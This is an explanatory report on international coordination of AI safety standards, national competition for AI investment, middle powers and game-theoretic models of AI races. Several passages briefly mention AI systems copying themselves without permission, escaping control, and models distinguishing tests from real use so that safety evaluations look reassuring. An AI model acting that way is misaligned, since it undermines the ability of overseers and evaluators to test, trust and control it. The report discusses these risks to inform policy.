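# International coordination on AI safety standards and national competition for AI leadership

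## What safety standards, AI leadership and middle powers mean

International coordination on AI safety is governments' effort to agree on common rules for how companies build, test and release advanced artificial intelligence. It mainly concerns frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and the few companies that train it, called frontier developers. The same governments also compete for AI companies, data centres and researchers, so they often want to attract the firms they might regulate. Politicians and scholars disagree about how far the two aims conflict.

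In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November 2026, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee complained that British ministers have no legal right to examine a frontier model or demand evidence of its safety before release, and no power to halt a release they think dangerous. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. He said that no single country could pass such a law, and that one that tried might find it had "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, 2026). He also doubted what Britain could do alone, partly because the United States and China do most frontier development (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026).

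Such a law would cover OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, whose data centre Britain also wants. In September 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UK, a project with the chipmaker Nvidia and the British cloud company Nscale to install about 8,000 AI chips in north-east England and perhaps 31,000 later. In April 2026 it paused the project, saying it would go ahead when conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs*, 2026). *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK as energy costs and copyright rules block the path* (The Next Web, 2026) identifies the regulation as copyright rather than safety law, and adds that British industrial electricity costs more than four times the American price. It is also unclear how firm the plan was. According to a Guardian investigation, OpenAI had apparently not visited a key site before the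 announcement (Stan, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*, 2026).

The pause is therefore poor evidence that safety tests drive investment away. Ministers are still in an awkward position, since they would be testing the products of a company whose money they are still seeking. In November the growth minister said that data centres would continue to be built as "essential infrastructure" (Chen, 2026, *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*).

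### Four forms of safety standard

A safety standard, in the broad sense, is any stated requirement about building, testing, reporting on or restricting AI. It can be a technical standard, a voluntary pledge, a national law or a treaty.

A technical standard is a specification that engineers and auditors can check a product or an organisation against. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies issued in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems. It is voluntary, but it can become binding if a customer writes it into a contract or a legislature refers to it. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to have met the matching legal requirement.

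Voluntary pledges are public promises by companies or governments, and the usual penalty for breaking one is embarrassment. Britain relies on this kind of cooperation to test frontier models. Its AI Security Institute does the testing and is an example of an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the institute but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release or disclosure of incidents, and that nothing has to happen when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. Private evaluators work on similar terms. They report inconsistent access and say they get days for testing when they would want weeks, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues,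 2026). However, Constantin, citing the Guardian, writes that British officials fear the institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a regulator.

National law can set binding rules, which have legal force and a penalty for breach. The EU's AI Act of 2024 counts as national law here, although a bloc of states passed it, because it applies directly in each of them. Under the Act, companies that provide the riskiest general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European AI Office or face fines. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). California's Senate Bill 53, a state law of 2025, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. South Korea has also legislated a threshold based on training computation.

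A treaty binds the states that ratify it, and it affects companies only through those states' laws and agencies. The main example is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, adopted in 2024. It lets states exempt national security, and the main check on each party is that it must report to the others on what it has done. A stronger treaty could in principle stop governments from undercutting one another's standards, which no national law can do, but only if each government could verify that the others were complying and penalize violations.

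A standard's legal form is only a rough guide to how closely companies follow it. A Japanese interviewee told Schwab and colleagues that companies in Japan read a ministry's guidance as meaning "obey", and that government purchasing gives them much of the incentive to comply that fines provide elsewhere.

### Rules on building and rules on deploying

Some safety rules apply to development. They set out what a company must test for while it trains a model, how it must contain the model, and when it must stop. Others apply to deployment, meaning the sale and use of the finished model. Examples include a ban on using AI to impersonate an election candidate and a requirement that hospitals report when an AI system has injured a patient.

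Training determines much of what a model can do, and every product built on the model inherits those abilities. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can produce it depends on the training data and safety tuning, which one company controls, while the images may appear in any country the model reaches. A criminal ban on making them lets the police act afterwards, but only a requirement on the model itself can remove the ability beforehand. Rules on use and rules on models are therefore poor substitutes for each other.

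A state that hosts the developer can enforce development rules with ordinary legal powers. Its inspectors can visit the premises, and its courts can order staff to produce records or stop a training run. The company could escape only by moving its people and computers abroad. Any other state has to work through its own market, by forbidding the sale of a model until the developer shows that it has passed a test. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, has this power in mind when he argues that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. It works if the developer wants British customers more than it wants to avoid the test. Reynolds in effect assumes that the developer would rather avoid the test.

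Control of a market, however much bargaining strength it brings, gives no influence over models that developers use only internally, and little over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that Chinese developers are releasing more open-weight models, which are hard to control once released.

*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that Reynolds's own government nonetheless tabled a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October 2026 that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Using this power against an unwilling firm in San Francisco would be harder than legislating for it, because ministers would need something of the firm's within their legal reach, such as a data centre. Building a data centre creates legal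 jurisdiction, according to The Next Web, which makes the point about copyright. Attracting AI companies can therefore add to a state's power over them, even though wanting to attract them makes the state slower to use it.

### What governments compete for

AI leadership has no agreed measure. Politicians mention private investment most, because it brings companies and tax revenue. They mention computing capacity almost as often, and in July 2026 the European Commission invited bids to build up to seven very large AI computing centres with as much as €10 billion of public money. Researchers are scarcer than either, and safety institutes need to hire from the same small pool as the companies they examine. Exports matter too, and can include services as well as models. The British committee thinks the country could sell AI assurance, which means testing and certifying other people's systems.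 Armed forces also want AI for intelligence, cyber operations and weapons, which adds a military element to the rivalry between Washington and Beijing that competition for ordinary investment lacks.

An AI hub is a country or city that attracts AI companies, data centres, researchers and capital. It may be strong in only part of the AI stack, which consists of the energy, chips, data centres, models and applications that an AI service needs. Some governments also pursue "sovereign AI", or national control over the technology, though they disagree about whether that means building AI systems or owning and running imported ones.

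Two countries dominate AI, and one of them is far ahead in private investment. The figures below come from the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI).

| | Private AI investment, 2025 ($bn) | Private AI investment, 2013–25 ($bn) | Newly funded AI companies, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 285.9 | 757.3 | 1,953 |
| China | 12.4 | 131.8 | 161 |
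| Britain | 5.9 | 34.1 | 172 |
| France | 4.4 | 15.6 | 84 |
| Canada | 4.3 | 19.6 | 79 |

American companies received about 83 per cent of the 2025 world total of $344.7 billion. OpenAI alone raised $40 billion in March 2025, more than all British AI companies together had raised since 2013.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) uses the same data to compare nearly $286 billion in the United States with a reported $12.4 billion in China, and it rightly warns that the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed funding. Stanford HAI counts private financing rounds, such as venture capital, for companies that have raised more than $1.5 million. It separately estimates that Chinese government guidance funds, which are state-run investment funds, put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That sum covers more than two decades, so it can't be compared directly with a single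 year's total. The ratio of 23 to 1 overstates the American lead in funding, but even if all $184 billion had arrived in 2025, China would still have been some $90 billion behind.

Financing rounds also exclude what established companies spend from their own revenue. Brookings cites an estimate that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will together spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. European public spending on AI is much smaller. Britain, the largest public spender in Europe, committed about $1.6 billion in AI contracts from 2013 to 2024, according to Stanford HAI.

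China is much closer to the United States when measured by notable AI models than by dollars. According to South Korean science ministry figures that Brookings cites, 59 of the notable models of 2025 were American, 35 were Chinese and eight were South Korean. Model counts are the better indicator of who can enforce rules on AI development, and the United States and China lead on both measures.

### Which countries count as middle powers

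Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a middle power is. Some define it by economic and military strength, others by regional influence or conduct in international organisations, and some governments claim the label for themselves. Writers on AI tend to use the term more narrowly, for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues object that defining the term by wealth leaves out countries such as Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the more demanding duties for AI providers. They instead define a middle power in AI as a country that hosts no frontier developer but has some influence over how companies deploy their models.

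The rest of this report uses a similar definition, in which a middle power is a state or bloc that has no frontier developer of its own but whose market, expertise or diplomacy still carries weight. This definition is useful because it picks out the governments that face the legal problem of dealing with models built by companies they do not host.

France and Canada are borderline middle powers. Each has a company that trains and releases general-purpose models, Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada. Schwab and colleagues still count both countries as middle powers because, by outside estimates, neither company had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the Californian threshold, by July 2026, though one large training run could change that. Britain is harder to classify. It is in their sample, but Google DeepMind, which helps build Google's most advanced models, has its head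 office in London. Because DeepMind's owner, Alphabet, is American, Britain can be counted as having no frontier developer of its own. But British authorities can reach DeepMind's London offices and staff in a way that Canadian or Japanese authorities cannot.

Middle powers can seek influence by convening, which means hosting talks, setting agendas, choosing participants and drafting texts. They can also seek leverage, the ability to change another state's conduct by granting or withholding something it needs. Europe, Japan and South Korea have some because American AI depends on their chipmaking equipment, materials and memory chips, but the United States has more. In June 2026 an American export-control order required the developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until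 Washington lifted the controls. Brookings treats the episode as proof that dependence is risky. The episode gives some support to Reynolds's fear of losing access, but the order came from the American government, so it does not show that a developer would abandon Britain over a safety test.

### The main forums

*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) follows the political scientist John Ruggie in defining multilateralism as the coordination of relations among three or more states on the basis of generalised principles. Natorski finds that states have both added AI to the work of existing organisations and set up new bodies for it, and that states still make the final decisions even where companies and campaigners take part.

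Among the existing organisations, the United Nations has the widest membership and works through General Assembly resolutions and the Global Digital Compact of 2024. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, develops technical standards and holds the yearly AI for Good summit in Geneva. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted AI principles in 2019 and has since written widely used definitions of AI incidents. The G7 group of large advanced economies began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, the first multilateral effort aimed specifically at the most advanced systems. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, produced the 2024 convention. Britain will chair the G20, a group of the largest economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027.

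Among the newer bodies, the AI summits that began in Britain in 2023 bring governments and developers together to issue declarations and pledges. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links government specialists who test models. The REAIM summits deal with military uses of AI. Pax Silica, an American-led group with 24 signatories by September 2026, aims to secure the supply of minerals, chips and computing power. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 founding members, including Kazakhstan, which has also signed up to Pax Silica.

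## How competition between countries can weaken safety rules

A company that dislikes one country's safety rules can sometimes do the same work in a country with weaker ones, a practice called regulatory arbitrage. This threatens rules on development more than rules on deployment, because a developer can choose the site of its next data centre but has to sell where its customers are. Existing buildings and staff are harder to move, so most of the investment at stake is future investment. Ministers who believe that a company would leave may also soften the rules before it moves anything.

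If every government reasons this way, they may all end up with weaker rules than any of them wanted. The outcome depends on what each government stands to gain from loose rules and how much harm it expects from them. A small example with invented numbers shows how.

### A two-country example

Suppose two countries both host frontier developers, and each must choose strict or loose safety rules without knowing the other's choice. Loose rules save a country the cost of compliance, c. If only one country chooses loose rules, it also takes investment worth g from the other. If either country chooses loose rules, both suffer an expected harm H, because the effects of an accident or misuse involving a powerful model would cross borders. Expected harm is the probability of the damage multiplied by its size, so a 1 per cent chance of losing 200 counts as 2.

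If both countries are strict, each gets 0, and the other payoffs are measured against this outcome. If only one is loose, it gets c + g − H and its strict rival gets −g − H. If both are loose, neither draws investment from the other, so each gets c − H. In the table, c is 1 and g is 3.

| Payoff to a country | H = 0.5 | H = 2 | H = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both strict | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loose, rival strict | 3.5 | 2 | −1 |
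| Strict, rival loose | −3.5 | −5 | −8 |
| Both loose | 0.5 | −1 | −4 |

When H is 0.5, a country does better with loose rules whatever its rival does. Both countries also end up better off, with 0.5 each instead of 0. The same reasoning holds for any H below 1, the cost of compliance. A treaty requiring strict rules would not help in these cases, because the rules would cost the two countries more than the harm they prevent.

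When H is 2, each country still does better with loose rules. It gets 2 instead of 0 if its rival is strict, and −1 instead of −5 if its rival is loose. Both therefore choose loose rules and get −1, although both would have got 0 with strict rules. Neither wins the investment worth 3 that was part of the reason for loosening. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and in the example it arises whenever H is between 1 and 4. In this range, a promise to be strict gives little assurance, because each government would gain by breaking it even if it were certain the other would keep its word.

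When H is 5, a country facing a strict rival gets 0 by being strict and −1 by being loose, so it stays strict. If the rival is loose, the country gets −8 by being strict and −4 by being loose, so it will be loose too. The situation is therefore stable when both countries are strict and when both are loose. This is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. It arises whenever H is greater than c + g, which is 4 here.

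Which of the two outcomes occurs depends on how much the countries trust each other. In the example, strict rules are the better choice for a country if it thinks the probability that its rival will also be strict is greater than (c + g)/H. This is 80 per cent when H is 5 and 50 per cent when H is 8. A government that estimates the harm at only just above c + g must therefore be nearly sure that its rival will be strict, while one that fears a catastrophe can choose strict rules with less certainty.

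Evidence about the expected harm, H, can therefore change governments' incentives even if their aims stay the same. If testing convinced both governments that H was 5 rather than 2, each would keep a treaty it would otherwise have broken, as long as the other kept it too. Testing might also show that H was 0.5, which would remove the case for strict rules.

A smaller g has a similar effect. With H at 2, cutting g from 3 to 0.5 lowers the threshold from 4 to 1.5 and turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Governments could lower g by agreeing not to compete for investment through lax rules, or by holding imported models to the same standard as domestic ones. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models an extreme version among companies. In the model, three racing developers take AI from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists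 in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. If every developer published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the 69-month pace without a rule. Gan notes that real releases are late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals can read them too.

### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that governments care about their own payoffs, not about being ahead. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) instead assumes that each state values its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Safety work slows capability growth in that model, so each state cuts it to the minimum. If each country in the table above similarly subtracts half of its rival's payoff from its own, the prisoner's dilemma lasts until H reaches 11 instead of 4. If each subtracts all of its rival's payoff, the shared harm cancels out. Being the only one to loosen its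 rules is then worth 7 to a country however large H is, so evidence of danger would not change its decision.

Much of the argument about whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on whether states care only about how they fare relative to their rivals. Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that states put survival first, and they conclude that a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is a trust dilemma, which has the structure of a stag hunt. A state that puts survival first can't dismiss a threat to its own survival because its rival faces the same threat. The assumption that states care only about relative outcomes is more plausible for harms that both countries would survive.

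The example also assumes that a second country with loose rules adds nothing to the harm. If two such countries caused twice as much harm as one, strict rules would be the better choice whenever H was above 4, whatever the rival did, and the problem of trust would disappear. Which assumption is right depends on the danger, since a single escaped system might do all the possible damage, whereas the harm from accidents in hospitals or power grids adds up.

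The example assumes that both countries know H and agree on it. In practice, governments act on their beliefs, and companies have an interest in shaping those beliefs. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American officials and AI firms use the race with China as an argument against regulation at home. It quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who wanted to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". If such arguments lead governments to overestimate g, they will act as though they were in a prisoner's dilemma even when they are actually in a stag hunt.

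Finally, the example assumes that strict rules are enforced. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) treats regulators as players with their own interests. In its basic model, enforcement costs a regulator money and brings in no extra income, so the regulator always does better by enforcing the rules poorly, however heavy the penalties on developers. The problem eases if governments reward regulators for catching unsafe developers, or if users can see which regulators do their job and avoid AI systems overseen by the others. Two countries could therefore sign the same strict standard and still have loose rules in practice if their regulators don't enforce it.

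### Models of races between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. For each team, winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

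If none of n teams knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or full safety if that value is 1 or more. Here e is the enmity between teams, and μ is how much capability matters to winning relative to skimping on safety. With full enmity and μ at 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. Halving the enmity in the two-team case reduces the chance of disaster to zero.

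If both teams know each other's capabilities, the 50 per cent risk rises to about 67 per cent, because a leader that can see its rival is close has a reason to take chances. This is limited evidence against inspections and shared testing, because the teams in this model choose only once and have no agreement to monitor. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust their speed as they observe each other. In that model, hidden capabilities make restraint harder because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so transparency is more useful when competitors can react to what they learn.

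Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, examine when regulating a race helps the people in it. Players develop AI safely or unsafely, and copy whoever is doing well. Unsafe players move faster but risk a setback that wipes out their gains, with probability p for those who always ignore precautions. When the prize is close and large, the results fall into zones much like those in the two-country example. If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, the group does better with unsafe development when p is below 0.33, and players choose it. When p is above 0.78, the risk is high enough that players choose safe development without regulation. Regulation improves the outcome only when p is between these two values, because players then choose unsafe development even though the group would do better with safe development.

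The results change when the prize is distant. Players then benefit mainly from the returns on each step and tend to become cautious, and under some conditions the group would benefit from more risk-taking. Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator needs to know how long the race will last, which is among the hardest things to know about AI. They measure welfare as the average payoff to the racers, which excludes harm to anyone else, so regulation could well help in more cases when the whole world is considered.

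### Models of races between states

The study closest to the two-country example is *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND. In it, two countries race to build AI that can replace people in most economic and military tasks. Each can develop it at a normal pace or accelerate by neglecting safety, and if either accelerates, both suffer the same harm. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the expected gain from accelerating against a cautious rival exceeds this harm. If winning is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and accelerating raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 75 per cent, the expected gain is 2. If the harm is greater than 2, neither country benefits from accelerating while the other is cautious, but each still benefits from accelerating if the other does.

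Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly. A country that cheats then risks retaliation in later rounds, but the game ends as soon as either country succeeds. Cooperation is therefore easier when both think success is unlikely soon, and when careful development earns more than reckless development in the meantime. Philip Root, also writing for RAND, is less hopeful about repetition. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the dominant outcome of a single encounter between the United States and China is mutual sabotage. Repeated play makes the rivalry worse, as do new weapons and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Conditions for cooperation could appear when Root adds risks that accumulate for both sides.

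Countries competing over AI are rarely equally advanced. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, one of which may be ahead, that each choose between pausing and racing to superintelligence, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe from racing. When the states are equal, the winner takes everything and there is little doubt about what superintelligence requires, a joint pause becomes stable once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good. Above about 8.9 times, each state would pause even if the other raced. Greater technical uncertainty lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither state can be sure that racing would bring victory. When one state is well ahead, it may prefer to pause while the other races because it sees its only chance to win, so evidence of danger that persuades the leader to pause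 may not persuade its rival.

A 2026 forum essay, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, reaches a similar switching point with simpler arithmetic. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe is enough to turn the race into a stag hunt, in which each side does best to hold back if the other does too. Fudenberg and Koh model firms but think their results might apply to the United States and China. In their model, racing is the only outcome at low risk, both racing and restraint are possible at medium risk, and at high risk restraint is still possible but racing is not.

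The agreement among these models is weaker evidence than it appears. Nearly all of them assume a harm that falls on both sides and then calculate the point at which it outweighs the prize, which makes a switch at some point inevitable. None of them measures where the real race stands relative to that point. The 15 per cent in Roussel and colleagues comes from surveys of AI researchers, and two of the paper's authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence until it is safe. The models do refute the common argument that a race must be a prisoner's dilemma simply because each side fears the other.

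Even when both sides would rather be strict, each needs to know that the other is complying. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how long a pause between two countries could last if inspections cost money and either country might secretly restart. In this scenario, the follower begins six months behind and gets 81 per cent of its early progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stopped alone, the follower would catch up in 12 months.

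A joint pause protects both countries, but computing power keeps growing while it lasts, so a secret restart takes less and less time to succeed. After two years, the follower could catch up in under six months. Deterring a restart takes more and more monitoring, and after about 19 months this costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the price of monitoring extends this to nearly 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. These dates come from an illustrative scenario and could be far off. The mechanism is more credible than the dates, and it implies that a treaty limiting AI development would need either inspections that get cheaper over time or an additional limit on computing power.

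### Choosing between two standards

Some disputes over AI rules are mainly about whose standard to adopt, rather than about cheating. The EU and California, for example, set different computing thresholds for their rules on the most powerful models. A single threshold would be easier for developers to work with and would make it easier for governments to share test results, but each side would rather keep its own. In a simple model of such a dispute, Country A gets 3 and Country B gets 1 if both adopt A's standard, the payoffs are reversed if both adopt B's, and both get 0 if they fail to agree.

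*Battle of Sexes Games*, a set of university lecture slides by Jost, uses the same payoffs under the game's traditional name. Once both countries have adopted A's standard, B has no reason to leave, since it would get 0 instead of 1. The agreement therefore needs no inspectors, but it is difficult to reach because each country has an incentive to hold out for its own standard. The game also has an equilibrium in which each country insists on its own standard three times out of four. In that equilibrium, they fail to agree more than 60 per cent of the time, and each gets 0.75 on average, less than the 1 it would get by accepting the other's standard.

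The political scientist Stephen Krasner studied such disputes in *Global Communications and National Power: Life on the Pareto Frontier* (1991). The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes from which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Both standards in the example lie on it. Krasner argued that scholars of international cooperation had concentrated on market failure, where better information and well-designed institutions can make everyone better off, and had neglected conflicts over which point on the frontier to choose. He argued that the relative power of states mattered most in those conflicts.

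Krasner studied radio, telecommunications and satellite observation of the Earth. States settled purely technical questions with little conflict, as with the radio spectrum before the 1970s. When they agreed on the need for a common rule but wanted different ones, bargaining power largely determined the result, and they reopened old agreements when new technologies shifted that power. Where power was very unequal and states disagreed about basic principles, as in radio broadcasting, they made no common rules and the stronger states did as they pleased. In *How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light on the real one*, Farrell (2024) draws on the political scientist Jack Knight to argue that power also shapes social rules in general, more than most economists think.

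A large home market can give a country bargaining power. Suppose A's market is large enough that A gets a payoff of 2 from its own standard even if B rejects it. A will now refuse B's standard, which is worth only 1 to A, and B must choose between A's standard and nothing. Mediation by a third country could speed up the agreement but would not by itself improve B's terms.

AI negotiations can contain several of these games at once. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests how AI models behave in strategic dilemmas, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt and standard-setting as a coordination problem. A remedy for one may be useless for another. For example, inspections can reassure a government that fears cheating, but they don't help two governments agree on whose standard to adopt.

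### A country that bears the harm but has no developer

Most countries are not competing for AI leadership. Suppose that a third country hosts no frontier developer, so loose rules save it nothing, but it suffers harm H whenever either of the two hosts has loose rules. When H is 0.5, the two hosts are each 0.5 better off with loose rules and see no problem, while the third country is 0.5 worse off. The third country wants both hosts to have strict rules whenever H is above zero.

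The country's own development rules would not reduce H, and strict ones might drive away a data centre it hoped to attract. It therefore has an incentive to urge others to adopt strict rules while keeping its own light. To change the outcome, it must change the hosts' payoffs, for example by closing its market to models developed under loose rules. If that lowers a loose host's payoff by m, the hosts' threshold for a stag hunt falls from c + g to c + g − m. With H at 2, m would have to exceed 2. Few countries have a large enough market to achieve this alone, and the attempt could backfire if developers withdrew their models and the hosts kept their loose rules.

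Regulating local companies that adapt and sell foreign models is easier, but this can also backfire. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist firm that adapts it for a particular use. They share the revenue, and both can spend money on safety. If a regulator sets a low safety minimum for the specialist alone, the developer can cut its own spending, knowing the specialist must make up the difference. The final product can then be less safe than with no rule.

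In one numerical example with three specialist firms, a minimum safety standard for the specialists alone reduced the safety of two of their products. Adding a minimum for the developer prevented this. For some settings, Laufer and colleagues find that well-chosen minimums for the developer and the specialist leave both better off, since each can rely on the other to do its share. The model has a single regulator and no rival states, but it describes a real difficulty for a country that can regulate the specialist but not the developer. The effect should be weaker in a small market, where the developer earns too little to adjust its safety spending to local rules.

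## The case for agreeing common rules first

Two groups argue that governments should agree on at least the most important AI rules before each settles its own. Many AI safety researchers think the worst dangers of frontier AI cross borders, so only shared limits can contain them. China and many developing countries say that if a few rich states write the rules, those states will stay ahead. These countries want access to AI and a vote on how the world governs it. A country that hosts no frontier developer but suffers from other countries' loose rules also has a reason to want common ones.

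### Why one country's caution may not be enough

The safety argument starts from the claim that severe harms from AI cross borders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts under Yoshua Bengio, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into misuse, malfunctions and systemic effects such as lost jobs. The claim is strongest for biological weapons. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon. A contagious disease would spread whichever country the model came from. The claim is much weaker for a hospital's faulty diagnostic system, which mainly harms that hospital's patients and which a national regulator can deal with alone. The argument therefore supports common rules for a limited class of dangers, with most uses of AI left to national law.

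The argument for common rules also assumes that a country's own caution gives it little protection from another country's model. Singapore could ban a dangerous model, and a criminal abroad could still use it to attack Singapore's banks. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, made a similar point at a discussion in New Delhi in February 2026, saying that small states cannot dictate the rules for AI systems that originate elsewhere, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). Countries can still defend themselves to some extent, for example by repairing software faults quickly or stockpiling vaccines. The assumption therefore holds only where defence is slower or more expensive than attack.

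Competition is also said to punish caution, though in the game models it does so only under some conditions. There is some sign of this among companies. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic, told the New Delhi audience that the greatest danger was a "cut-throat race" inside the leading laboratories, and that investors could no longer restrain companies able to raise money elsewhere. By November 2026, executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX had urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). One would expect a developer that is afraid to stop alone to ask for a general slowdown while it continues to build, but a developer that only wanted good publicity might do the same.

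If all three premises hold, states need shared limits, but not every state has to join at the start. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI estimates that the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent (reported in Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). An agreement between the two could therefore cover most frontier development. Other states would have to join eventually, because developers could otherwise move to them. The safety argument makes a stronger case for an early agreement between the United States and China than for a universal treaty.

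Supporters of common rules want governments to agree on them before the dangers are certain. The UN panel argues that policymakers need evidence, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act on it. It found that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. But an early rule can restrict the wrong thing. Teo pointed to aviation, where regulators set the distance between aircraft on a runway only after long research and simulation. Governments could reduce the risk of restricting the wrong thing by agreeing early on who must test and report, and setting numerical limits when they know more.

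### Red lines, inspectors and a global framework

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which the journalist Maria Ressa presented at the UN General Assembly. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on a short list of things that nobody may build or use AI to do, with robust enforcement. Possible red lines include giving an AI system authority to launch nuclear weapons and letting one copy itself without human permission. Governments that disagree about privacy or free speech might still accept prohibitions like these, but compliance would be hard to check. An inspector would have to find out whether a model can copy itself, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes a reassuring result harder to trust.

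Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in New Delhi in February 2026 that the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to coordinate AI and respond quickly as circumstances change. The IAEA's inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert civilian nuclear material to make them. Inspectors for AI could count advanced chips and large data centres in much the same way, although a finished model is far easier to copy and hide than uranium.

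The comparison is less encouraging when it comes to whom the agency inspects. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites to open to the IAEA and keep their weapons programmes closed. An agency for frontier AI, by contrast, would have to inspect the United States and China above all.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, made the broadest proposal at a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026, when he asked states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). They could begin with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026).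 The next day he told the Security Council that states should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods for verifying risks. He also wanted AI makers to answer for their products as makers of aircraft and medicines do (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) gives the fullest account).

Guterres did not specify who would do the testing or what would happen to a model that failed. He can't oblige any state to negotiate, and his term ends on 31 December 2026, so a successor will have to take up the proposal. By setting this timetable, he also concedes that governments will miss the red lines campaign's deadline.

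### Why developing countries want access and a vote together

Few countries have taken much part in writing AI rules so far. In 2024 a UN advisory body examined seven prominent international AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Seven rich countries belonged to all of them, and 118 countries, mostly in the developing world, belonged to none. Natorski likewise finds that only a few states participate continuously in the most important initiatives. The UN figures support the claim in Economic Daily's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, that developing countries' representation is seriously inadequate.

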